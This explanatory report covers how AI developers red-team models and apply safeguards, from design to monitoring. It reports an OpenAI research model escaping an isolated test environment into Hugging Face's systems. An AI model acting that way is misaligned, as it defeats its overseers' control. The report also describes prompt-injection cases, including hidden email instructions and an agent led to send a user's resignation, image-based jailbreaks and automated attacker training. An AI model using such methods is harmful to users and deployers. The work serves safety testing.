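# How AI developers red-team their systems for misuse and apply safeguards from design to monitoring

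## What red teaming for misuse is and where safeguards sit in a system's life

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before outsiders do. Large AI developers use it partly to learn how people could use their models and products to cause harm. The results help them decide which protections to build and whether a product is ready for release. The practice takes its name from military exercises and much of its method from computer security. It spread through the AI industry as companies began to sell products built on large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge quantities of text to produce text.

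Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, a conversational search product, is a well-documented early case. In October 2022 the company learned of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had not yet released, and expected its own teams to want it for their products. *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong, describes two rounds of testing. In the first, more than 20 specialists in fields such as law, security and engineering attacked the raw model, before Microsoft had added any protections of its own. With no fixed list of targets, they looked for as many kinds of failure as they could find. Later, as Bing Chat matured, more than 50 specialists attacked the product with its protections in place, in weekly sprints aimed at particular features and risks. They started from the list of risks that the first round had produced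 and found others that were not on it. Microsoft concluded that many risks depend on the application, so a developer has to test both the bare model and the product built on it.

The *model* is the trained network, in this case GPT-4, and the *system* is the whole product around it, including its filters, tools, data and user accounts. A *red team* is a group of people, often helped by software, who attack either one on the owner's behalf. *Misuse* is when a person uses an AI system to cause harm, which excludes harm that a system causes by acting against its instructions. A *safeguard* is any measure that makes misuse harder, less likely to succeed or easier to detect; industry documents often call it a mitigation. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. Many jailbreaks reword a forbidden request, split it into innocent-looking steps or place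 it in a misleading context.

### From war games to language models

Ray's 2024 article for Microsoft, *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, traces the term "red teaming" to Cold War simulation exercises at the US Defense Department, in which red teams played the Soviets and blue teams played the United States and its allies. Computer security specialists later adopted the term for staff who try to break into their own employer's systems. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed Microsoft's AI red team in 2018 and staffed it with security experts. Meanwhile, another Microsoft group, under Forough Poursabzi, was studying whether generative AI could do harm even without a security breach. The two groups joined forces and recruited a linguist, a neuroscientist and a national security specialist, among others.

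"Red teaming" has a broader meaning in AI than in conventional security because the threats differ. A conventional intruder has to get past a barrier, for example to steal data, while someone who misuses a language model may need only an ordinary account and a persuasive request. The Frontier Model Forum defines AI red teaming as a structured search for "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats", and Microsoft's team also looks for biased or invented answers, which can hurt people even without an attacker. Readers therefore learn little from a company's bare statement that it red-teamed a model, which could refer to biologists probing for weapons knowledge or to a general search for offensive replies.

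### How it differs from benchmarks and capability evaluations

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that testers put to every model and score in the same way. It is useful for comparing models, or two versions of one model, but it is a poor guide to what a determined person can do because the questions do not change in response to the answers. A model could refuse every harmful request on the list and still comply when a user rewords one. Red teamers use what they learn from each refusal to decide what to try next.

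Their results are harder to compare, since they depend on who attacked, with what skill and for how long. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, conceded in its contribution to the Frontier Model Forum's case studies that red teaming was "more art than science". The two methods do help each other, though. Microsoft's weekly sprints on Bing Chat could not measure how often a failure would occur across millions of conversations, but Microsoft used examples from them to build larger test sets that could.

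A capability evaluation measures what a model can do without its safeguards. For its 2023 biology tests, for example, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts to find out whether its models knew enough to help an attacker. It taught the experts to jailbreak the models and gave them an interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools used on its public products. One alarming answer would not have been enough to show that a model could help, because serious harm of this kind requires accurate help across many separate tasks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' policies by the independent evaluation group METR, lists among their shared features an intention to test in ways that do not underestimate what a model can do. A refusal in a capability evaluation is therefore a measurement error, although it is the result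 the developer hopes for when testing safeguards.

Anthropic still called its biology exercise red teaming, and this overlap in names is common. Readers of any such result need to know whether the safeguards were on or off. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the order in which many developers run both kinds of test. They first assess capability. If the model crosses a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards, they add those safeguards and then test how well the safeguards work.

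### Five stages in the life of a system

Writers divide AI development into slightly different stages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) follows it from system design through data, training and evaluation to deployment and maintenance. Five stages are enough for a discussion of misuse.

| Stage | What the developer decides | Safeguards that enter | What passes to the next stage |
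|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Which attackers and harms to plan for | Usage rules; limits on tools and permissions | A threat model and a list of help to withhold |
| Training | What the model learns and what it refuses | Data filtering; refusal training | Successive versions of the model, with known weak spots |
| Pre-release testing | Whether the safeguards match the model's abilities | Repairs to refusals and filters | Test results and an estimate of the remaining risk |
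| Release | Who gets which capabilities, and how quickly | Live screening; identity checks; staged access | Usage records and automatic alerts |
| Monitoring | Whom to stop and what to repair | Human review; account suspensions; reports to outsiders | New jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, sent back to earlier stages |

The threat model developed during design describes who might attack the system, with what resources, by what route and to what end. Developers use it to choose safeguards, and testers need it to know which attackers to imitate, because a filter that stops a curious amateur may not stop a funded group with months to work.

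Training and testing overlap in practice. For GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually had 41, who tested early versions of the model and then versions with partly developed safeguards. For GPT-4o, the company gave more than 100 outside red teamers snapshots from different points in training over several months before release, as it reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Starting early matters because a developer can still retrain an unfinished model. If testers find a weakness a week before launch, the developer has to add a hasty filter or delay the release.

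When testing a finished system before release, many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have. This can include higher request limits or even access to the model's internal parameters. The Frontier Model Forum compares this to security tests in which the hired intruder starts from inside part of the network. The results should somewhat overstate the danger, which is safer than understating it.

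A developer can release a system in stages, first to a few closely observed partners, then to verified customers and finally to the public, adjusting its safeguards at each stage. Open-weight models are harder to safeguard because anyone can download, run and alter their parameters. Once the files are released, the developer cannot recall them, and filters on its own servers do not cover copies run elsewhere. The developer also has little ability to monitor what happens on other people's machines.

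The order of the stages can change for the most capable models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". The company will not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

### Five families of safeguard

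The Frontier Model Forum sorts safeguards by how they work:

- Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge or skill out of the model, for instance by removing documents from its training data.
- Behavioral alignment trains the model to refuse harmful requests, whatever it knows.
- Detection and intervention uses classifiers (models that score text or internal activity for signs of misuse) and human reviewers to find dangerous exchanges and stop them.
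- Access control settles who can use which capabilities, and what the model itself can reach.
- Support for outside defenders gives governments, researchers and others useful information and tools, such as better screening of DNA orders.

Developers apply capability limitation and behavioral alignment during training, so these safeguards stay with the model wherever it is deployed. Detection and access control are part of the system around the model. A developer can change them in days without retraining the model, but they work only when people use the model through that system. Support for defenders is outside the product and matters most when the other safeguards have failed and someone has obtained help with misuse.

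*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the research organization GovAI, is a newer list that also has five entries: data filtering, post-training techniques, monitoring, access control and pre-deployment evaluations. Four correspond closely to families on the older list, but GovAI counts evaluation as a safeguard practice and leaves out support for outside defenders. The Frontier Model Forum treats evaluation as a check on safeguards, which seems the more careful usage because an evaluation stops nobody by itself and protects the public only where a bad result can change or delay a release.

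### Why developers use several at once

Every type of safeguard has known weaknesses. Filtering training data strictly enough to remove dangerous knowledge would make the model worse at medicine and security work, because much of that knowledge is also useful. Users can also supply some of the missing material in conversation. Training a model to refuse changes its behavior but doesn't remove its knowledge, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on only a few dozen harmful examples can undo it. Classifiers can miss a request spread across several accounts. Human reviewers judge ambiguous cases better but cannot read everything. Safeguarding is harder in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*, OpenAI cites this overlap as its reason for not relying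 on any single safeguard in the field.

Developers usually rely on defense in depth, the use of several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same attempts. Suppose refusal training and a classifier each stop 90 percent of attempts. If their failures are unrelated, one attempt in a hundred gets through (0.1 × 0.1), but if every jailbreak that defeats the refusal training also defeats the classifier, one in ten gets through and the classifier adds nothing. Developers therefore have reason to combine safeguards that use different evidence. For example, a linear probe, a classifier that needs very little compute and reads the model's internal activity instead of its text, may flag an exchange whose wording looks harmless.

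Repeated attempts raise the chance of misuse. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer monitors use and closes the account after the fifth attempt, that chance falls to about 5 percent, provided identity checks keep the person from opening another account.

Each layer of safeguards adds cost or delay and blocks some legitimate requests. This over-refusal tends to build up as a developer adds layers. Companies therefore vary the mix of safeguards. For example, a model that reliably refuses harmful requests may need fewer restrictions on who can use it. Safeguards can also interfere with one another in ways that testing each one alone does not reveal, so developers test them separately and then together.

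### OpenAI's account of its own life cycle

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, applies defense in depth to the company's whole process. The scheme above has five stages, but this one has three: research, internal deployment (use by employees) and external deployment (use by customers). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Four kinds of protection apply across the stages in varying proportions. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists them as alignment, security and isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring and response.

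The research stage, which covers training and part of testing, is the least related to misuse. OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring at this stage, mainly to contain the model itself. In July 2026, one of its research models escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human misuser being involved. OpenAI also red-teams its isolation at this stage, using teams of its own strongest models to try to break out.

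Internal deployment is not a separate stage among the five. It most resembles pre-release testing, but employees are using the model for ordinary work. The model has access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, while classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons run in the same configuration that the public will get. This use produces a record of alerts that laboratory tests alone would not, and staff review it before release to see whether the model's underlying behavior has changed.

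External deployment covers both release and monitoring. Before release, OpenAI attacks the system again with automated tools and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. After release, AI agents and human reviewers search for users engaged in misuse. They can combine evidence from several accounts, which a filter reading one conversation cannot do. OpenAI also limits some of its stronger cybersecurity and biology capabilities to vetted specialists.

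Design is not a separate stage, and monitoring appears in all three stages instead of coming last. The placement of monitoring is the more important difference. Monitoring only at the end suits misuse, since the public cannot misuse a model it cannot reach, but OpenAI now also watches for models that misbehave before anyone outside the company has used them. The reviews between stages do have some effect. OpenAI says it has delayed some models because they did not yet meet its safety standards, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example.

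## How a company's red team plans and runs a test

Red teams call a planned test of one system, or of a few related ones, an operation. Microsoft's AI Red Team explains its method with the example of an assistant that summarizes a user's email and a scammer who wants to use it against that user. The same example can illustrate an operation from the first plan to the final retest.

### Working back from the harm

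Microsoft's red team begins with what a system can do and where people will use it, then looks for attacks that would have serious consequences there, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. A team could instead try every attack in its catalog on the new product, but many of the failures it found would hurt nobody. For the email assistant, one serious consequence is that a user loses data or money to a scam. The team can work backward from that loss. The user has to click on a malicious link, so the assistant has to display one, and for that the scammer has to get text into the assistant's input. That last step is easy because anyone can send an email.

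According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic planned its 2023 biology tests in a similar order. The company first worked with outside experts to define the most important threats. It then identified the barriers whose removal would make an attack much more likely, and designed tasks to test whether a model could help someone overcome them.

The system's abilities determine how widely the team has to search. Microsoft found that larger models tend to know more about harmful subjects and follow instructions more closely, and that they can respond to encoded requests. The setting matters too, since the same model might help a novelist in one product and summarize medical records in another. An email assistant that can send messages could do harm that one limited to summarizing them could not. For agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, Microsoft's *Responsible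 AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists further risks, including misuse of the agent's tools, permissions that expand beyond what anyone intended and false information planted in the agent's memory.

The plan also has to settle who the imagined attacker is and what would count as success. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions for this stage: which version of the model is under test, which safeguards are already in place, and whether the testers' resources resemble those of a real attacker. A team that skips such questions may be unable to tell whether the product resisted attack or the test was too short. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks, and two of the cases in the 2024 review involved six or seven months of testing before release.

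### Microsoft's five-part scheme

Microsoft's team describes every attack under the same five headings. In the email example, the scammer uses *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads so that the model follows them.

| Heading | What the team describes | Email example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The complete model or product under test | An assistant that summarizes a user's email |
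| Actor | The person the red team is imitating | A scammer |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods used and the steps needed to repeat it | The scammer sends an email containing hidden instructions |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | The model has trouble telling instructions from the data it is meant to summarize |
| Impact | The harm that follows | The summary contains a malicious link, which could steal data or install harmful software |

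The scheme separates the weakness from the impact, which helps because the same flaw can do very different amounts of damage. If the assistant could only summarize, the scammer would still need the user to click, but if it could also send email, the same hidden instructions might make it forward private messages without a click. Engineers would use the "weakness" entry to find a repair, and managers would use the "impact" entry to decide how urgent the repair is.

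As well as attackers, Microsoft's team imitates ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, including people who turn to a chatbot when they are distressed.

### From the first attack to the retest

Testers usually start by hand. Once they find a promising approach, they can use software, such as Microsoft's free tool PyRIT, to try many variations of it. For the email assistant, they might vary where the instructions appear, how they are worded and what the user asks the assistant to do.

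Red teamers need to record each successful attack in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. This is harder with a language model than with ordinary software, because the same input can produce different answers. A useful record includes the version of the model, its settings, the whole exchange and the number of attempts that failed. Without these details, an engineer may try the attack once, see a harmless answer and close the case.

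Microsoft then rates severity with what it calls a bug bar, a scale that sorts common security flaws and harmful content into categories and severity levels. The company links this scale to a central list of dozens of risks, which helps its teams handle problems consistently before and after release.

The red team then hands its findings to the product teams, which have to fix the risks. In the weekly sprints on Bing Chat, testers documented their results and took them to the groups responsible for measuring and reducing risks. For the email assistant, a product team might mark incoming messages as untrusted so that the model can distinguish them from its instructions. The team might also limit what the assistant can do if an attack still gets through.

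This division lets testers attack a design they have no stake in defending, but they depend on other people to act on what they find. In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues suggested that for every exercise, the organization should specify who is responsible for each repair and how it will hold them accountable. They often could not tell from companies' public accounts whether a developer had adequately addressed the risks its red team found.

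Finally, the red team attacks the repaired product. It has to try variations as well as the original attack, since a hasty fix may block only the exact wording in the bug report. Microsoft's team calls repeated rounds of attack and repair "break-fix cycles". It aims to keep making the system harder to attack successfully, and doesn't expect to make it perfectly safe.

### What Microsoft's operations found

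By October 2024, Microsoft's team had completed more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. SC Media gives the mix as 45 percent apps and features, 24 percent models, 16 percent plugins and 15 percent copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. About three quarters of the products were therefore systems built around a model. The team ran 67 operations in 2024, as the technology news site DIGIT reported, and more than 100 in 2025.

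In one operation, testers examined whether a language model could run a scam by itself. They combined the model with speech-to-text and text-to-speech software and had it use known persuasion tactics. The resulting system could carry on a fraudulent conversation aloud without a human scammer. Speech software is harmless in itself, and a benchmark of written questions would probably have missed the danger of the combination. The testers showed that someone could build such a system, but they did not measure how many people it would fool.

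Another operation found a flaw that had little to do with AI. A service that used generative AI to process video relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. An attacker who uploaded a malicious file could have reached the company's internal resources and gained greater privileges. Better refusal training would not have helped, because the weakness was in conventional software and took conventional security skills to find.

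Simple attacks were often enough. A model that could read images refused to give advice on identity theft, but gave it when the testers wrote their instructions on top of a picture. Real attackers have stretched a company's logo to fool AI tools that detect fraudulent websites. Siva Kumar, the team's founder, makes the same point in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*. Researchers can use a computer search to find strings of characters that break a model's safeguards, but Microsoft's team found none of these strings in jailbreak discussions on Reddit, Discord and other sites, where simple handwritten jailbreaks were very popular.

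Methods posted on Reddit are good evidence of what casual misusers do, and a reason to test low-effort attacks first. They are weaker evidence about a well-funded group, which has no reason to post its methods there.

Siva Kumar also reports that larger models were easier to jailbreak than smaller ones because training had made them more likely to follow instructions. But in the 2026 study by Feffer and colleagues, a leading commercial model resisted attacks better than the open-weight models tested, which suggests that a developer's safeguards can outweigh the effect of size.

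### Who does the testing

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company divides testing by risk. A central red team, independent of the product teams, tests the models and products that Microsoft classes as high risk. Product teams generally test everything else themselves, with expert guidance, and the company reviews their results before launch. In its voluntary commitments, Microsoft (2023) had promised to use independent testers for high-risk systems, citing a practice from the financial industry.

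The classification therefore decides whether anyone outside the product team will attack the product. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026. Its red team ran a little over 100 operations in 2025, so it can have tested only a small share of those products and features, even if some operations covered several.

The central team is unusually varied for a security group. It includes specialists in social psychology and biological weapons, as well as military veterans and people who have been in prison. Its members speak 17 languages, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Telugu or Mongolian.

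Google divides the work by subject. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission describes an AI Red Team that uses the company's intelligence about real threats to imitate attackers and recommends improvements. A separate Content Adversarial Red Team looks for weaknesses in Google's AI systems before launch. The company also holds live hacking events for outsiders. According to The AI Track's *Google Publishes 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, the content team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. Google's exercises and Microsoft's operations may differ greatly in size, so the two totals don't show which company tests more.

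OpenAI drew heavily on outsiders to red-team GPT-4. It picked 41 experts for their research or experience in the risks they were to examine, and their fields included chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI acknowledged afterward that some risks remained and that the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation.

Anthropic has used both specialists and members of the public as testers. Its biosecurity experts worked from a defined threat, but in a 2022 exercise the company gave crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, a broader instruction to make the AI behave badly. They produced 38,961 attacks, which Anthropic published. With limited time for each task, some of them kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get. In a more structured 2021 exercise, Meta's researchers gave testers categories of harm with definitions and criteria. These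 early exercises are a poor guide to how Anthropic and Meta organize their staff in 2026.

### Who can delay a launch

Finding a serious flaw does not give a red team the power to stop a release. Microsoft pledged in 2025 to pause development and deployment if it identified a risk under its Frontier Governance Framework that it could not sufficiently mitigate, but this pledge doesn't give its red team a veto. Google has a separate launch review for Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory.

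Outsiders have trouble seeing who makes the final decision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lack clear decision authority or genuinely independent audits. It credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits.

In a 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues argue that employees have a conflict of interest and will probably never recommend blocking their own company's product, while outsiders might recommend it but usually lack the power to enforce it. They examined six exercises, including those on Bing Chat, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. All six found problematic behavior, and none led to a decision not to release the model.

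That record is less damning than it seems. The cases came from published reports and news stories, and a company is less likely to publicize tests of a model it quietly abandons. Developers could also have made repairs that justified release. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that safety standards can delay a launch, but not that a red team can do so against management's wishes.

### Why companies bring in specialists

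A tester with no training in biology can see that a model has answered a dangerous question but cannot tell whether the answer is correct. A confident reply may contain an error that would ruin the attempt, and an attacker may find the solution to a problem that was holding them back in a reply that looks unremarkable. Cybersecurity testers similarly have to judge whether attack code would work on a real target and whether it adds anything to tools that are already public. Siva Kumar therefore regards human experts as essential for assessing dangerous capabilities, even though the team has automated much of its other work.

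Some of the necessary knowledge is also hard to find inside a software company. When Microsoft first tested GPT-4, it gave a small group of national security specialists access to the raw model and interviewed them about the risks. It now uses outside specialists routinely. In the year covered by its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft worked with ten firms specializing in general AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes with expertise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute allow government specialists to test Microsoft's models and safeguards.

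In July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* explains that finding many of the most serious failures takes expertise, languages or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully supply. Through the program, Microsoft has made gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its red-team operations directly.

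The disclosed gifts are modest. The University of Washington received $25,000 for Emily Tseng's research, according to *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026). NYU (2026) reported the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. Because the money is unrestricted, researchers can study questions that Microsoft did not choose and might not welcome, and they don't have to test a Microsoft product. The specialist network should do more for the company's own testing, but Microsoft has so far published little that would help readers judge it.

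### What the work costs the people who do it

Red teamers spend their days trying to produce the material that safeguards are meant to prevent, and they have to read the results. Microsoft's team advises organizations to let testers step away when they need to and to provide mental health support.

Automation reduces this burden less than one might expect. In the 2026 study by Feffer and colleagues, AI models wrote all the attacks and scored all the responses, but the authors still had to read a sample to understand what had happened. The sample included accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. They argue that people who review the output of automated attacks are exposed to much the same material as people who write attacks by hand, and that researchers should plan for this.

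### Whether a red-team result can reassure anyone

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* mainly criticizes the term itself. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers and six company cases, and found no agreement on what red teaming should cover, who should do it or what should follow from the results. They accept that the practice is useful, and note that in every case it revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But they say that habitually offering it as an answer to every safety concern verges on "security theater."

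Poor disclosure makes the problem worse. Only three of the six cases came with public examples of the harmful behavior testers found, and none came with a full account of what the exercise cost. Developers have a good reason to withhold details of working attacks on public models, since attackers could use them, but that reason doesn't apply to the cost or to a list of untested risks.

The 2026 study adds experimental evidence that the instructions given to a red team influence what it finds. Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions that organizations, including Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set to target harm to a person's autonomy, body or mind, at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each version and aimed them at five open-weight models, for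 a total of 22,500 attempts. Another model judged which of the 20,812 usable responses were harmful. The researchers then compared attack success rates, the share of attempts that obtained the harmful help sought.

Instructions that contained examples had a success rate of 21.7 percent, compared with 14.4 percent for those without. Instructions that defined harm had a lower success rate than those that didn't, 15.1 percent compared with 18.7 percent. Examples may give the attacker something to imitate, while a formal definition may make the target more likely to recognize the request as harmful and refuse. Medium-length instructions did worse than either short or long ones.

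More specific instructions did not reliably make attacks more successful. Attacks succeeded 18.3 percent of the time when the instructions named only a broad type of harm, 16.1 percent when they named a narrower category and 17.3 percent when they named one specific harm. The rise from 16.1 to 17.3 percent came entirely from psychological harm. On one well-guarded model, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9 percent with the broadest instructions to 5.3 percent with the most specific, apparently because naming a serious danger triggered refusals. A company that tested only with specific requests would have judged that model's safeguards to be much stronger.

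The type of harm testers were asked to look for also mattered nearly as much as which model they attacked. The paper estimates that a typical change of target model multiplied the odds of success by about 1.31, and a typical change in the type of harm by about 1.24. Starting from a success rate of 17 percent, the first change would raise it to roughly 21 percent and the second to roughly 20 percent.

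These results need some caution because the attackers were AI models, and people might respond differently to the same instructions. The examples and definitions came with the five original sets, so part of their apparent effect could be due to other differences between those sets. The properties of the instructions explained only about 6 percent of the variation in outcomes. The main findings did hold when a more capable commercial model was used as attacker and as target. Four of the nine authors work at Google, which also helped fund the research.

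Developers concede much of the criticism. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in 2023 that the meaning of AI red teaming was unclear, and offered its own definition. Microsoft says red teaming is for discovering risks, while systematic measurement and reviews before release help to decide whether a product is safe enough. This is a reasonable defense of red teaming, but it makes the case for a product's safety depend on the measurements, and Microsoft's researchers have found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in the use of AI models as graders.

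Feffer and colleagues recommend that developers publish the instructions they gave testers along with any success rate. If the exact text would help attackers, a developer could still describe its main features, such as its length, the harms it named and whether it included examples. Readers could then at least distinguish a harm that testers looked for and didn't find from one they weren't asked to look for.

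## How attacks are generated and scored by machine

Software can write attacks and evaluate the replies in a loop, which a tester would otherwise do by hand. A person sets a goal, such as getting an email assistant to reveal private messages. An attacking model proposes an input, and the target (the model or product under test) responds. A *grader*, a person or model that judges whether a response counts as harmful, then scores the response. If the score is low, the attacking model can use the target's reply to write a better attempt. The software logs high-scoring exchanges for the red team to examine.

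A model with strong safeguards may refuse to write attacks. For this reason, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) note in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that an older model often makes a better attacker. They add that a newer model makes a better grader because it is more sensitive to intent and context.

### PyRIT and garak

Microsoft's red team developed the free tool PyRIT from scripts written for single tasks. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) divides the tool into six parts. Datasets supply goals and ready-made attack templates. Converters change an attack's form, for instance by translating it or placing it in an image. Targets deliver the attack, which can mean querying a model, sending an email or editing a web page. Scorers grade the reply, and memory stores the exchange, including the wording before and after conversion. An orchestrator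 runs the other parts in order and determines the next step after each reply.

A simple orchestrator can send a large set of inputs once each and collect the scores. In a more elaborate mode, an attacking model holds a conversation with the target and changes its approach as it goes, while a scorer checks every turn. Microsoft tried this on Gandalf, a game with ten levels of difficulty in which a chatbot guards a password. The attacking model got through the first four levels. In one of the published exchanges, the chatbot listed the letters in its password but omitted a repeated one. The scorer still recorded a success because it checked for something that looked like a password, without checking that it was the right one.

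The team also used PyRIT before releasing Phi-3, a family of small open-weight models. Over six weeks, it tested candidate versions for 15 categories of harm, imitating attackers of low and intermediate skill who made single requests or held longer conversations. Testers still ran the intermediate attacker's conversations by hand. After several rounds of repair, the models gave fewer harmful responses in every category. The percentages of harmful responses don't show how often ordinary users would get them, because the testers wrote their inputs to provoke such responses.

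NVIDIA's garak is a simpler scanner modeled on Nmap, a program that sends messages across a network and analyzes the replies (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024, *garak*). A user chooses a model to test and a set of probes, each of which looks for one kind of weakness and may send thousands of inputs. Detectors check the responses, and the final report lists the most successful probes first.

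Most of garak's probes follow a fixed plan, so a team can easily repeat a scan after changing the model. The fixed plan also limits coverage, as Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge. Some detectors only look for keywords associated with a known jailbreak and will miss a harmful answer that doesn't contain them. To reduce these problems, garak also has detectors based on trained classifiers and a probe that adapts to the target's replies. Garak remains in use as a first check. For example, in *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), the software company Red Hat introduces it to developers who want to test a model on hardware they already own.

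### Why a reward for success produces near-copies

A developer can also train the attacking model with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, receives a score called a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If it finds an attack that works 90 percent of the time, small variations on that attack will earn a reward nearly every time, while a new idea will usually earn nothing. Training therefore favors repetition, even though the developer learns almost nothing from the hundredth copy of an attack.

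OpenAI published an influential attempt to solve this problem in November 2024. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, split the task in two. A language model first produced a varied list of goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for grading. The researchers then trained an attacker to achieve those goals through a sequence of attempts, with a reward that multiplied several scores:

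reward = success × closeness to a sample attack × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

The attacker was scored on closeness to the sample attacks only for the first attempt in a sequence, and on difference from earlier attacks only for later attempts. The sample attacks rarely worked, but they were varied, so staying close to them kept attacks on different goals distinct from one another. The brevity score stopped the attacker from padding an old attack with extra text to make it look new.

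Because the scores are multiplied, a very low score on one part drags down the whole reward. Ignoring the score for brevity, a later attempt that scores 0.9 for success but 0.1 for difference from earlier attempts earns 0.09. One that scores 0.6 on both earns 0.36, so the attacker earns more from a new attack that is somewhat less reliable.

The researchers also had to decide what made two attacks different, because an attacker could reuse one template and change only the subject, such as from theft to fraud. They therefore removed the part of each attack's numerical representation that reflected its goal and compared the rest, which they treated as its style.

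In the jailbreak experiments, attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5 generated attacks meant to elicit unsafe responses from GPT-4 Turbo, a larger OpenAI model. A higher variety score means the attacks differed more from one another.

| How the attacker was prepared | Overall variety | Variety of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown one example, with no further training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
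| Rewarded for success alone | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Also rewarded for meeting specific goals and staying near the examples | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Also rewarded for differing from earlier attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Rewarded for differing in style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Rewarding only success produced attacks with little variety, almost exactly as the researchers expected. Their full method produced much more varied attacks, but its success rate was 17 percentage points lower. On prompt injection, the full method succeeded 35 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the untrained attacker.

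The attackers achieved their assigned goals less often than these figures suggest. The success rates in the table come from OpenAI's general moderation tool, which flags many kinds of unsafe text. When the researchers checked whether responses met the specific goal assigned, the success rate of the attackers rewarded for difference fell to 3 percent. These attackers had mostly learned to get any kind of unsafe response from the target. Results also varied widely between training runs. Beutel and colleagues warned that an attacker could earn rewards by fooling the grader instead of finding a weakness in the target.

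### What developers used in 2025 and 2026

By early 2025, Microsoft had used PyRIT to move its red-teaming operations from fully manual testing to testing with automated support, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). OpenAI trained specialized automated attackers for its products, including one that searched for prompt injections against the agent in Atlas, its web browser. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), this attacker could test a draft attack in a simulator, see the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the draft several times before submitting it. The company's attacker had an advantage over real ones because outsiders cannot see the agent's reasoning.

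The Atlas attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a malicious email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the discovered attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, replaced the 2024 method's difference score with a more varied set of opponents. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained the attacker and a group of defending models at the same time. The attacker earned a reward for a successful attack, and a defender earned one for resisting and finishing its original task. Once a defender learned to resist an attack, the attacker had to find another. In early trials with a single defender, attackers often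 settled on a narrow class of attacks. Using a group of defenders with different weaknesses gave the attacker an incentive to probe each one.

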